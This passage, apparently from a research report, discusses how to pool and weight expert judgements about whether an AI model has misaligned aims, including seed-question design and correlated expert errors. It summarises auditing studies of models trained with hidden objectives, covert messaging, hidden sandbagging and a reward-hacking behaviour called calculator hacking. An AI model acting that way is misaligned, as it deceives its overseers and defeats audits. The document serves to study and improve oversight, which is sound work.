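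Cross-validation also shows only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions, which may resemble each other more than they resemble the target questions. Critics doubt that a reliable and valid measure of expertise can be constructed to base weights on. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that one such critique had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful.

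Hemming, Hanea and colleagues take a position between the two camps in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They applied the classical model to eight groups, totalling 58 experts, who had used the IDEA protocol to answer 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 with both equal weights and optimised performance weights, though the performance-weighted pools were more informative. In some groups, the performance-weighted pool's best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues found no guarantee that performance weighting will help, and think seed questions are mainly useful for checking whichever pool the organisers use.

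### Weighting by reputation

Choosing the better experts by reputation requires no seed questions, but Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and the opinions of peers rarely predict who will beat the group average.

In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tested citation-based weights on seven panels from a study of nuclear accidents. They weighted each expert by how many papers by other panel members cited them. On the product of accuracy and information, these weights did better than equal weights on five panels but worse than performance weights on all seven. The performance weights had an advantage because they were scored on the same seed questions used to set them, but the citation-weighted pools were sometimes very inaccurate. On a panel about the early health effects of radiation, the citation-weighted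 pool had an accuracy score of 0.002, against 0.09 for equal weights.

That panel had one expert whom none of the others had cited. Leaving that person out would have lowered the performance-weighted pool's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.02. Citations also favour older scientists, who have had longer to collect them. On a panel about an AI model's aims, they would probably favour people from the organisations that publish most, but working at one of those organisations doesn't show that someone can judge a particular model.

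### Averaging answers or averaging distributions

Equal weights can give very different results depending on how the experts' judgements are combined. For quantities, one simple method is to average the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. A linear pool averages their probabilities instead, so it puts half of the probability around each expert's interval.

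In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the shortcut of averaging the experts' quantiles produced intervals that failed a calibration test at the 5% level. It also gives worse point estimates than linear pooling. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the linear pools, with and without performance weights, were both close to 200.

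Across 570 such questions, averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as those from the equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching to the linear pool. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only a little over a tenth, even though they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them.

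### One panel, four formulas

The choice of formula also matters when each expert gives a single probability. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model has misaligned aims at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%, and the organisers weight them equally.

The linear pool is the average of the probabilities:

(0.5 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 30) / 5 = 7.7%.

The log-odds pool averages the experts' log odds. A probability *p* has log odds of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which are zero at 50% and negative below it. The five values are −5.29, −4.60, −3.89, −2.94 and −0.85, and their average *L* is −3.51. Turned back into a probability, this is

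1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)) ≈ 2.9%.

The median is the middle estimate, 2%. Extremising pushes a pooled value away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number greater than one. With a multiplier of 1.5, the log odds here become −5.27 and the probability about 0.5%.

The highest of these results is about 15 times the lowest. By comparison, giving the expert at 30% twice the weight of each colleague would raise the linear pool only from 7.7% to 11.4%. If a developer had promised not to release a model with more than a 5% chance of misaligned aims, it could release this model under any of the formulas except the linear pool. The organisers should therefore choose the formula before they see any estimates.

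Changing one estimate at a time shows which experts each formula responds to.

| | Original panel | 30% becomes 60% | 0.5% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.7% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Log-odds pool | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Log-odds pool, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.08% |

The linear pool moves a lot when one expert gives a high probability of misalignment, but hardly at all when one gives a probability very close to zero. The log-odds pool does the reverse in this panel, and a single answer of exactly zero would force it to zero whatever the others answered. Organisers who use the log-odds pool need to set a minimum answer, such as 0.1%.

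### What to make of the expert at 30%

The linear pool suits a panel whose members have different theories, when the organisers can't tell which is right. Perhaps the expert at 30% thinks the model's training often creates goals that audits can't find, and the other four think it rarely does. If each expert has a one in five chance of having the right theory, the probability of misaligned aims is 7.7%. The expert at 30% contributes six percentage points of that, and it would be a mistake to shrink this contribution just because only one person holds the theory. However, *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* warns that an equally weighted linear pool is vulnerable to uninformed or malicious members. For example, one person could deliberately block a release by answering 90%.

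The log-odds pool makes more sense if the experts are all reading the same evidence and misjudge its strength by random factors. Suppose the right answer is 1%, and two experts each miss it by a factor of ten, one saying 10% and the other 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, because the high error adds much more than the low one subtracts. The log-odds pool is almost exactly 1%. On this view, the expert at 30% has probably overestimated the risk for the same sort of reason that the expert at 0.5% has underestimated it.

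The median is the same whether the highest estimate is 6% or 99%. This is useful when an extreme answer may come from a misunderstanding, as with the panellist in the earlier example who used the wrong definition of an aim, but dangerous when the expert at 30% is the only one who read the raw transcripts and found something in them. The median can also be unstable on a divided panel. If five experts say 1% and six say 20%, the median is 20%, but it drops to 1% if one of the six switches to 1%.

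Extremising assumes that the experts have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts each start at a 50% probability that the model is misaligned, and each sees different evidence that favours alignment by four to one. Both will say 20%, so their average is also 20%. Someone who saw all the evidence would put the odds of alignment at sixteen to one, which makes the probability of misalignment about 6%. Extremising tries to recover that lower figure. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* reports good results from a method that extremises a weighted pool. The weights depend on how each forecaster thinks the others will answer, so the organisers don't need to know anyone's past performance.

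For this panel, extremising assumes that the expert at 30% has a little evidence against misalignment and that the other experts have much more. If all five had started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the right multiplier would be five, and the result would be about one in 43 million. Nobody should believe that figure, because experts on the same panel share much of their evidence. A multiplier of 1.5 is less extreme, but the organisers would have to justify it with results from similar questions.

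Pushing away from 50% is also wrong if the experts started from a different credence. Before seeing any evidence about this model, they might all have thought that 10% of such models have misaligned aims. The same multiplier should then push the log-odds pool away from 10%, which gives about 1.5%. If they had started at 1%, the pooled 2.9% would mean the evidence had made them more worried, and extremising should raise it to about 5%. The organisers therefore need to record each expert's credence both before and after they see the evidence.

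Whichever formula the organisers choose, they should publish all five estimates and the reasons for them alongside the pooled value. Five experts who all said 2.9% would produce the same log-odds pool as this panel, but a developer should respond differently to the two. With this panel, it can ask the expert who said 30% what they saw or believe, and perhaps run a test to show whether the others missed something. Publishing the estimates also lets readers who disagree with the formula apply their own.

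## Can experts be tested on questions about a model's aims?

Weighting experts by their scores makes sense only if those who do well on the seed questions also judge the target better. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model. In most fields, organisers can make this assumption plausible by choosing seed questions that closely resemble the target. This is hard for an AI model's aims, because nobody has a list of released models and their true aims.

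Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions require experts to predict something in the target's own field. Questions about that field's past, or predictions in a neighbouring field, are reasonable substitutes, and questions about a neighbouring field's past are a last resort. In one of their examples, the target was the effect of a parasite on an oyster species it had only just reached. No data existed, so the seed questions were about the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the target species. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate from neighbouring fields.

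A panel on misaligned aims would have to extrapolate in much the same way. Its organisers could take seed questions from models with planted aims, measurements a developer hasn't published yet, or problems people discover in models after release.

### Models with planted aims

Organisers know the answer for a model organism because they trained the flaw into it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it began to exploit others it had only been taught about. The teams had three days and knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three of the four found the objective, according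 to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the others could also study its weights and training data.

This was a good test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim at all, but it is only one seed question. All the teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so someone who calls every model misaligned would have been right. The teams also had to identify the objective, whereas a panel would estimate the probability that a model has one.

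Sheshadri and colleagues built a set of models that could supply something closer to a full set of seed questions. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using four combinations of training methods, for a total of 56 models. One model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in text that it believes will train other models. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering every user, are habits rather than aims, and a panel's organisers would have to leave out any that didn't meet their written definition.

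The auditor in these tests was an AI agent. A person can't be tested again on the same model after learning what was hidden. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22% of the time on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

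The agent's tools also made a large difference. With ordinary prompting, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 14 of 16 when it could also use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. If panellists each used their own tools, their scores would partly reflect the tools, so the organisers would need to give everyone the same evidence.

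The agent sometimes misread good evidence. One model became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on, and a tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Panellists would spend most of their time interpreting evidence that other people had collected, so seed questions ought to test how well they do that.

### From planted aims to real ones

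Planted aims may be easier or harder to detect than aims that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the aims they planted are easier to detect, because such narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to hide their abilities. They warn that a flaw deliberately trained into a model to fool auditors may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident. They also say that ten model organisms and one auditing team were too few to estimate how often such methods work.

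Results don't even carry over well from one model with a planted quirk to another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily the researchers' tools could find a quirk, and the methods that hid quirks best often differed between quirks and between base models.

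Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the outputs of the altered ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16% in these copies. An expert who relied on that tool and did well on the first group might do badly on the second. These results are for tools, though, and a skilled person might notice that a tool was failing and try another. Still, if a method can find a planted liking for Italian food in one model and miss it in another, organisers can't assume that it will find an aim nobody planted.

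The tools generally worked best when researchers could compare the altered model with the original. A panel assessing a new model will often have no version known to be free of misaligned aims to compare it with. Seed questions that allow this comparison would therefore be easier than the target question.

Training can also leave clues that have nothing to do with aims. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The quality of their conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They scored 47% on a scale where 100% means a classifier can't tell a model's reasoning text from the original's. Experts could get good scores by noticing that some models write oddly, but that wouldn't help them judge a released model whose developer had polished its writing.

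The damage can also make a planted behaviour harder to identify. Wang and colleagues looked at 19 of the models with quirks and found that the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into likely words, revealed more about the models that had kept more of their general knowledge. So damage may reveal that someone has altered a model but make it harder to tell how.

Even a set of well-made model organisms has a known base rate. If half the models in the set have misaligned aims, experts who learn this will start from 50%, but nobody knows what share of real models have such aims. Suppose an expert judges that the evidence about one model is four times as likely if it has misaligned aims. If the model comes from that set, the expert should answer 80%. For a real model, an expert who started at 2% should answer about 7.5% given equally strong evidence.

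The seeds can test whether the expert was right about the "four times", but not about the 2%. If panellists A and I from the earlier example read the evidence equally well, they would get similar weights, and the seeds would not help settle the disagreement caused by their different starting credences.

### Forecasts of measurements not yet published

Developers measure many things about a model before and after they release it. Experts could forecast these measurements, and the organisers could score the forecasts when the next system card or deployment report came out. These seed questions would concern real models and real training, and the experts couldn't look up the answers as long as nobody on the panel had seen the developer's unpublished results.

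Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such forecasts can be checked. The OpenAI researchers had a new model write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations, and used how often it misbehaved to predict how often it would after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model came out. Across this and two earlier models, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

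One prediction was much further off. The researchers expected a form of cheating called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A panellist who spotted this problem in advance would have deserved a better score than one who trusted the simulation.

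These predictions came from a procedure rather than from experts, but they show which questions would make useful seeds. Overall, the procedure was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its predictions were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Asking mostly about stable rates would reward experts for repeating the last report, so organisers would do better to ask about rates that are likely to change.

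The behaviour must also be common enough that the developer's sample is likely to include it. OpenAI calculates that if a model does something in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

Organisers could also ask experts to predict a developer's verdicts, though experts would then have to predict the company's behaviour as well as the model's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked 421 people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that risk. The other three medians had an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly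 worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Epoch AI suspects that some people had expected OpenAI to be more reluctant to report higher risks than it was.

Skill at such forecasts may not help with the target question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes a similar method for predicting when AI will match the full range of human abilities. The method would use tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and give more weight to people who did well. But the paper calls extending this to long-range questions an open problem.

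Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the 169 forecasters' accuracy on those questions with their views about risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This suggests that weighting these forecasters by accuracy would have done little to change the group's long-term estimates or settle its disagreements. It doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk, since nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

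The choice of seeds might have mattered more. Across the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. However, on four questions about AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 10%. Weighting the panel only by the AI questions would have favoured the experts, who were also more worried about extinction from AI. All four questions depended on whether AI would improve faster than expected, so they provide less evidence than four independent seeds would. Expecting fast progress is also different from being able to judge a model's aims.

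### Later discoveries about released models

Some models turn out to have problems that people missed before release. Organisers could record experts' credences that each new model has such problems, then score them years later against what investigators had found. These seed questions would be the closest to the target question, because they would be about the same kind of flaw in the same kind of model.

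Calculator hacking, for example, was a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. Organisers could have shown a panel such an audit and asked whether a new type of misbehaviour would appear after release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new form of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. An expert could have given a probability that this prediction would hold. However, a new way of cheating would still not show that the model had a misaligned aim.

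Later discoveries can confirm misaligned aims but can't rule them out. If organisers count every model without a discovery as a "no", they will reward experts for being too reassuring. Suppose that 10% of released models have misaligned aims, and investigators find them in one in five of those models. Only 2% of all released models will then count as a "yes". An expert who correctly says 10% for every model gets an average Brier penalty of 0.026, while one who says 2% gets 0.020 and would earn a higher weight despite being less accurate.

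Organisers could avoid this by asking only whether someone will publish a discovery, but then, as with the panel's earlier question about publication, the answers would also depend on how hard people look. They could also ignore the overall level of the credences and check only whether experts gave higher credences to the models that later proved to have misaligned aims. An expert who gave those models 20% and the others 5% has shown some ability to tell them apart, whatever the true base rate. Even this check could mislead, because investigators study popular models more closely, and an expert might do well just by giving those models higher credences.

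It would also take a long time. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait three years to learn which panellists to trust, and by then the experts may be working with different evidence and models. Organisers should still start keeping records now, because they can't collect honest forecasts of a discovery once it is public.

### How many cases a small probability needs

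Suppose an expert says there is a 2% chance that a particular kind of model has misaligned aims, and the organisers want to know whether the right figure is 6%. They need independent cases that the expert puts at 2%, and the true answer for each. Assume they are willing to reject the 2% figure one time in twenty when it is correct, and want an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true figure is 6%.

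With 150 cases, they should expect 3 misaligned models if the expert is right and 9 if the true probability is 6%. The number of rare events like these roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so

P(7 or more | mean 3) ≈ 3.4%,

P(7 or more | mean 9) ≈ 79%.

The organisers can therefore reject the expert's estimate of 2% if they find seven or more misaligned models. If they also rejected it at six, they would reject a correct estimate about 8% of the time. The earlier comparison of experts who said 2% and 10% needed about 1,900 seeds because the true rate was 5%, which made both experts wrong by similar amounts.

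Twenty cases would be almost useless. The organisers would find no misaligned models 67% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and 29% of the time if it were 6%. Even finding none would therefore be weak evidence for the expert's estimate. Testing smaller probabilities would take more cases, about 1,500 to distinguish 0.2% from 0.6%.

No set of model organisms described here is large enough. AuditBench has 56 models, but each behaviour appears in four of them and all the models come from the same base model, so the organisers couldn't treat them as independent cases. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so an expert who knew this would have no reason to answer 2%.

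Larger probabilities are much easier to test. Organisers would need only 17 cases to test whether an expert's "20%" should be 50%, again rejecting the 20% if seven or more turned out to be misaligned. This is a good reason to use seeds in which misaligned models are common, and to test how well experts judge the strength of evidence. But the organisers then have to assume that someone who can tell moderate evidence from strong evidence in such a set can also do so when misaligned aims are rare.

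### A test that organisers could run

None of the exercises described above used its results to weight the experts on a panel. A feasible test would be to give panellists an unlabelled mixture of altered and ordinary models and record their credences before revealing which models had been altered.

The organisers might prepare 60 models and use a separate random draw for each, with a 30% chance of planting a misaligned aim. They would tell the panellists about the 30% chance, but not how many models had a planted aim. Using separate draws stops panellists from working out the last few answers by counting.

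The other models should have had extra training too, perhaps to give them a harmless habit like recommending Italian restaurants. Otherwise, experts could score well just by noticing which models someone had altered. The organisers should plant aims with several training methods and in several base models, and check that the altered models still write and reason normally. Wang and colleagues found that moving an altered model's parameters partway back towards the original's preserved more of its abilities and natural style, although this can weaken the planted behaviour. The organisers would have to make new models for the test, because researchers have published most of the existing ones along with descriptions of what is wrong with them.

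For each model, all panellists would receive the same file, containing an audit report, a sample of transcripts, measurements of the model's internals and a description of its training. The training description is the hardest part to make realistic, because an accurate one would reveal the planted aim, and leaving it out would remove one of the four kinds of evidence a real panel would have. The organisers could hide the relevant training examples in a large collection of ordinary ones and give panellists tools to search it.

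As in the IDEA protocol, panellists would state their credences privately before and after a discussion. An independent person would keep the correct answers and time-stamped copies of the credences. The organisers could also compare the judgments made before and after discussion, and see whether discussion changes which panellists do best.

After the panel had judged all 60 models, the organisers would use 20 of them to set the weights and the other 40 to test the pools. The planted aims and training methods in the 40 should differ from those in the 20, and ideally a different group of researchers should have made the 40 models. If the organisers divided similar models at random, they would learn only whether experts could recognise the same aims and methods again.

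Forty models would be enough for a pilot but not a final verdict. If the difference between the two pools' Brier penalties has a standard deviation of 0.1 across models, the average difference over 40 models would have to be about 0.03 to reach twice its standard error. Detecting an average difference of 0.02 by the same standard would take 100 models. At an hour per file, the pilot would take each panellist about a week and a half of full-time work. Using several panels would show whether the result depended on a few unusual people, but a final verdict would still require more models.

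### What would favour performance weights

Performance weights would have good support if they did better than equal weights on the 40 test models, under both the Brier and logarithmic penalties, and if the result held for other panels and newly made models.

The evidence would be more persuasive still if the same experts also did better at forecasting changes in the behaviour of real models. An expert might recognise planted aims by spotting traces of artificial training, or predict a rate in the next system card by knowing how the developer writes its reports. Someone who did well at both tests would be less likely to have succeeded in either of these ways.

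Better scores on the 20 models used to set the weights, or on new models made with the same training methods, would be only weak evidence for performance weighting. Performance weights might also beat a linear pool simply because they produce more extreme probabilities, so the organisers should compare them with an equally weighted log-odds pool and an extremised one. If those pools did equally well, the organisers could get the same benefit without testing the experts.

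If performance weights did no better, equal weights would be the sensible choice because they take less work, although a pilot of this size could miss a modest advantage. Someone who answered 30% for every model would expect a Brier penalty of 0.21. If no pooled forecast had a lower penalty than that, the experts would be learning nothing useful from the evidence, and the case for publishing a reasoned verdict without a number would be stronger. Even if performance weights clearly did better, the experts might all share a mistake about aims that arise on their own, and the test would not reveal it because none of its models would have such an aim.

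## How shared errors limit what a panel can know

Averaging experts' judgments helps because their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when they are correlated, meaning that experts tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question.

The four positions also divide over a second question, which is how strongly errors would be shared among people judging a model's aims. Equal weights work best when the experts' errors are mostly independent. Performance weights can help if some experts avoided a mistake that the others made, but no weights help if everyone made it. Discussion can correct a shared mistake or spread it. Someone who prefers a verdict without a number can object that twelve experts who all say 2% will look like twelve pieces of evidence, even if they share the same mistake.

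### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For *m* independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual panel:

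*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on that number tends to be "remarkably low". They focused mainly on normally distributed errors, which are easy to work with and often a reasonable approximation.

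Twelve experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than two independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 12 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
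| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The spread of the experts' answers doesn't reveal the errors they share. If twelve experts' errors each have a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of √(6.5/12), or about 0.74. But their answers differ only because of the errors they don't share, which have a variance of 0.5. Someone who assumed the experts were independent and worked from that spread would calculate a standard error of √(0.5/12), or about 0.20, less than a third of the correct figure.

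Experts' answers are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The table uses correlations between errors, so these figures can't be entered in it directly. Experts can agree without sharing any errors, as two perfect forecasters would.

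### A bias that weighting can't remove

Let *t* be the log odds of misaligned aims that the evidence really supports. Suppose every expert has the same bias *b*, and expert *i* also makes an individual error *e*ᵢ, so that the expert's log odds are

*t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ.

If the weights *w*ᵢ add up to one, the log-odds pool is

Σ*w*ᵢ(*t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ) = *t* + *b* + Σ*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ.

The weights affect only the last term, so *b* remains in full whether organisers weight everyone equally or give all the weight to the best scorer.

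Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of misaligned aims, but every expert thinks a clean audit is five times as reassuring as it is. That error changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:45, so the experts' answers will centre on about 2.2%. Adding experts only brings the pool closer to 2.2%. A linear pool does no better, since a weighted average can't be higher than the highest answer. Extremising multiplies the bias too.

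Weights can help when only some experts have the bias. If three out of ten don't have it, giving those three all the weight will remove it, provided the seed questions identify them. If all ten have it and the seed questions reveal it, the organisers would do better to correct everyone's answers. For example, if a panel's odds on the seed questions were consistently five times too low, the organisers could multiply its odds on the target question by five. But this works only if the experts make the same mistake on both, and they might not if the seed questions are about models with planted aims.

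Shared bias also explains the upper limit on the effective number of experts. Suppose the shared error is a fixed amount on any one question, like *b* above, but varies across questions with variance τ², and each expert's individual error has variance *s*². The correlation between two experts' errors is then τ²/(τ² + *s*²). As the panel grows, the individual errors average out, and the variance of the panel's error falls towards τ² but never below it.

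### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two experts each start with a 10% credence that a model has misaligned aims, and each moves to 2% after looking at some evidence. Each expert's odds have gone from 1/9 to 1/49, which means they were multiplied by 9/49, or about 0.18.

If the two looked at entirely separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would multiply the odds by that factor twice:

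(1/9) × (9/49) × (9/49) ≈ 0.0037,

which is a probability of about 0.4%. If they both read the same audit report, that person would multiply only once and would answer 2%. If half of the evidence behind each expert's change in log odds was the same, the joint answer would be about 0.9%.

The experts' starting point can cause the same mistake. Multiplying their final odds, 1/49 by 1/49, gives about 0.04%, because this counts the initial 10% twice as well. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats such double counting as part of the general problem of a decision maker whose experts give dependent opinions because they share information.

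A linear pool gives 2% in each of these cases, so it never double counts. Readers can still double count if they take agreement as confirmation. Broomell and Budescu cite experiments suggesting that most people are highly confident in opinions that several advisers share. Organisers can help by publishing a list of what each expert read. If everyone on a panel received the same file, their agreement mostly shows that they interpret it the same way.

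### Shared training or shared assumptions?

Booker and Meyer (1988), in *Sources of and effects of interexpert correlation*, found that experts' estimates were correlated with how they had solved the problem, including the procedures they used and the assumptions they made. They found no correlation with any feature of the experts' professional backgrounds, although analysts have often assumed that experts in the same field err together because they tend to have similar training, see the same data and use similar tools. Experts whose assumptions were correct tended to give more accurate estimates.

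In *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Meyer and Booker describe two studies of this kind that they ran. They interviewed each expert intensively about their background, experience and reasoning, then looked for anything that could explain similarities between the answers. In both studies, the second of which had 31 experts, the answers depended on how the experts had solved the problem.

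Meyer and Booker didn't treat similar answers as proof of correlation. If five experts give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.65, the three low answers could have come from three unrelated lines of reasoning, even though an analyst may conclude that the panel contains only two independent opinions. To find out, the organisers have to ask how each expert arrived at the number.

These studies suggest that shared training matters mainly because it teaches people the same assumptions. Two graduates of the same university who approach a problem differently may be more independent than two people from different countries who approach it the same way. On a panel about a model's aims, knowing where people have worked would then be less useful than knowing, say, whether they think a model could hide a goal without leaving traces in its reasoning text.

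However, the studies could easily have missed a weak effect of background. Suppose background correlates at 0.4 with the choice of method, method correlates at 0.5 with the answer, and background has no other influence. Background and answers would then correlate at only 0.2, but with 31 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The experts also chose their own methods, so something else about them could have influenced both the method and the answer.

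Meyer and Booker add that the conclusion depends on how much detail the analyst uses to describe the experts. In a more detailed description than the one Meyer and Booker used, the experts had nothing in common that could have made them dependent.

Comparing experts with each other can't show the effect of something they all share, which is a more serious limitation when judging a whole field. If every expert had learned the same mistaken assumption, it would have shifted all their answers together, and neither their backgrounds nor their methods would have seemed to matter.

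Discussion can make experts' answers even more correlated. Meyer and Booker expect this in both face-to-face groups and Delphi panels, though first-round Delphi answers should be no more correlated than those from separate interviews. Organisers who want to know what the experts thought independently should therefore keep the first-round answers.

### When different evidence points the same way

Giving experts different evidence may not make them independent either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of *N* cues, such as medical test results, plus a random error:

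*x* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*_N *c*_N + *e*.

How closely two experts agree depends on how similarly they weight the cues, how much random error they make, how many cues there are, and how strongly the cues are correlated. In most realistic cases, the correlation between cues matters most.

Suppose eight cues each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One expert averages the first four and another averages the last four. The covariance between the two averages is 0.5, and each average has a variance of 1/4 + (3/4) × 0.5 = 0.625. If neither expert adds random error, their estimates have a correlation of 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, even though the experts use no cues in common.

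Something similar could happen on a panel about a model's aims. An expert who studies the model's behaviour in tests and one who studies its reasoning text use different evidence. But if the model recognised that it was being tested, both kinds of evidence might make its aims look better than they are, and both experts would be too reassured.

How experts weigh the cues matters less. Broomell and Budescu simulated four groups of 1,000 experts who used eight cues like these but weighted them differently, and the correlations between experts did not change much. But the simulated experts all agreed on which four cues were most important, so the simulation doesn't cover people who disagree about what counts as evidence.

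Broomell and Budescu also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts in four groups, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The experts' estimates agreed most (an average correlation of 0.88) in the group whose statistics were most correlated with each other (0.74 on average). They agreed least (0.61) in the group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.27. The model's predictions were within 0.08 of the observed agreement in all four groups, but the groups were so small that this is only a modest test.

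Accuracy explains only part of this agreement. The experts' estimates correlated with the players' actual value at 0.66 on average. If accuracy had been the only reason they agreed, two experts' estimates would have correlated with each other at roughly 0.66², or 0.44.

The model is less useful for explaining why a whole field might be wrong. Broomell and Budescu assume the experts are unbiased, so their formula explains why estimates rise and fall together from case to case but leaves out any constant error in one direction.

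### Tests for dependence in real panels

Researchers can use the seed questions in Cooke's classical model to check whether experts err together. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) does this using only whether each expert's median was above the true value. If the experts are independent, each combination of overestimates and underestimates should appear about as often as their individual rates of overestimating imply. Kallen and Cooke compared the actual combinations with simulations of independent experts.

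One panel had eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a release. On 8 of its 23 seed questions, all eight experts' medians were at or below the true value. If each expert's median had fallen there just as often but independently of the others, we would expect this on fewer than one of the 23 questions. The average correlation between pairs of experts in whether their medians were too high or too low was 0.55.

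Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in 12 of the 26 panels with usable results, which they note is fewer than many people would have expected. But the test needs many seed questions to detect dependence. It rejected independence in 12 of the 14 panels with at least 14 seeds, and in none of the 12 panels with fewer. The panels with few seeds may therefore have been just as dependent as the others, and a ten-seed panel on a model's aims would probably pass the test whether or not its members' errors were dependent.

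The test also can't detect a constant shared bias, because it takes each expert's overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate as given. If all the experts had been too low on every question, each would have had an overestimating rate of zero, and their unanimous errors would have matched what independence predicts. Organisers can find such a bias more easily by checking whether the panel's average is consistently too high or too low.

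### Remedies that only allow for shared error

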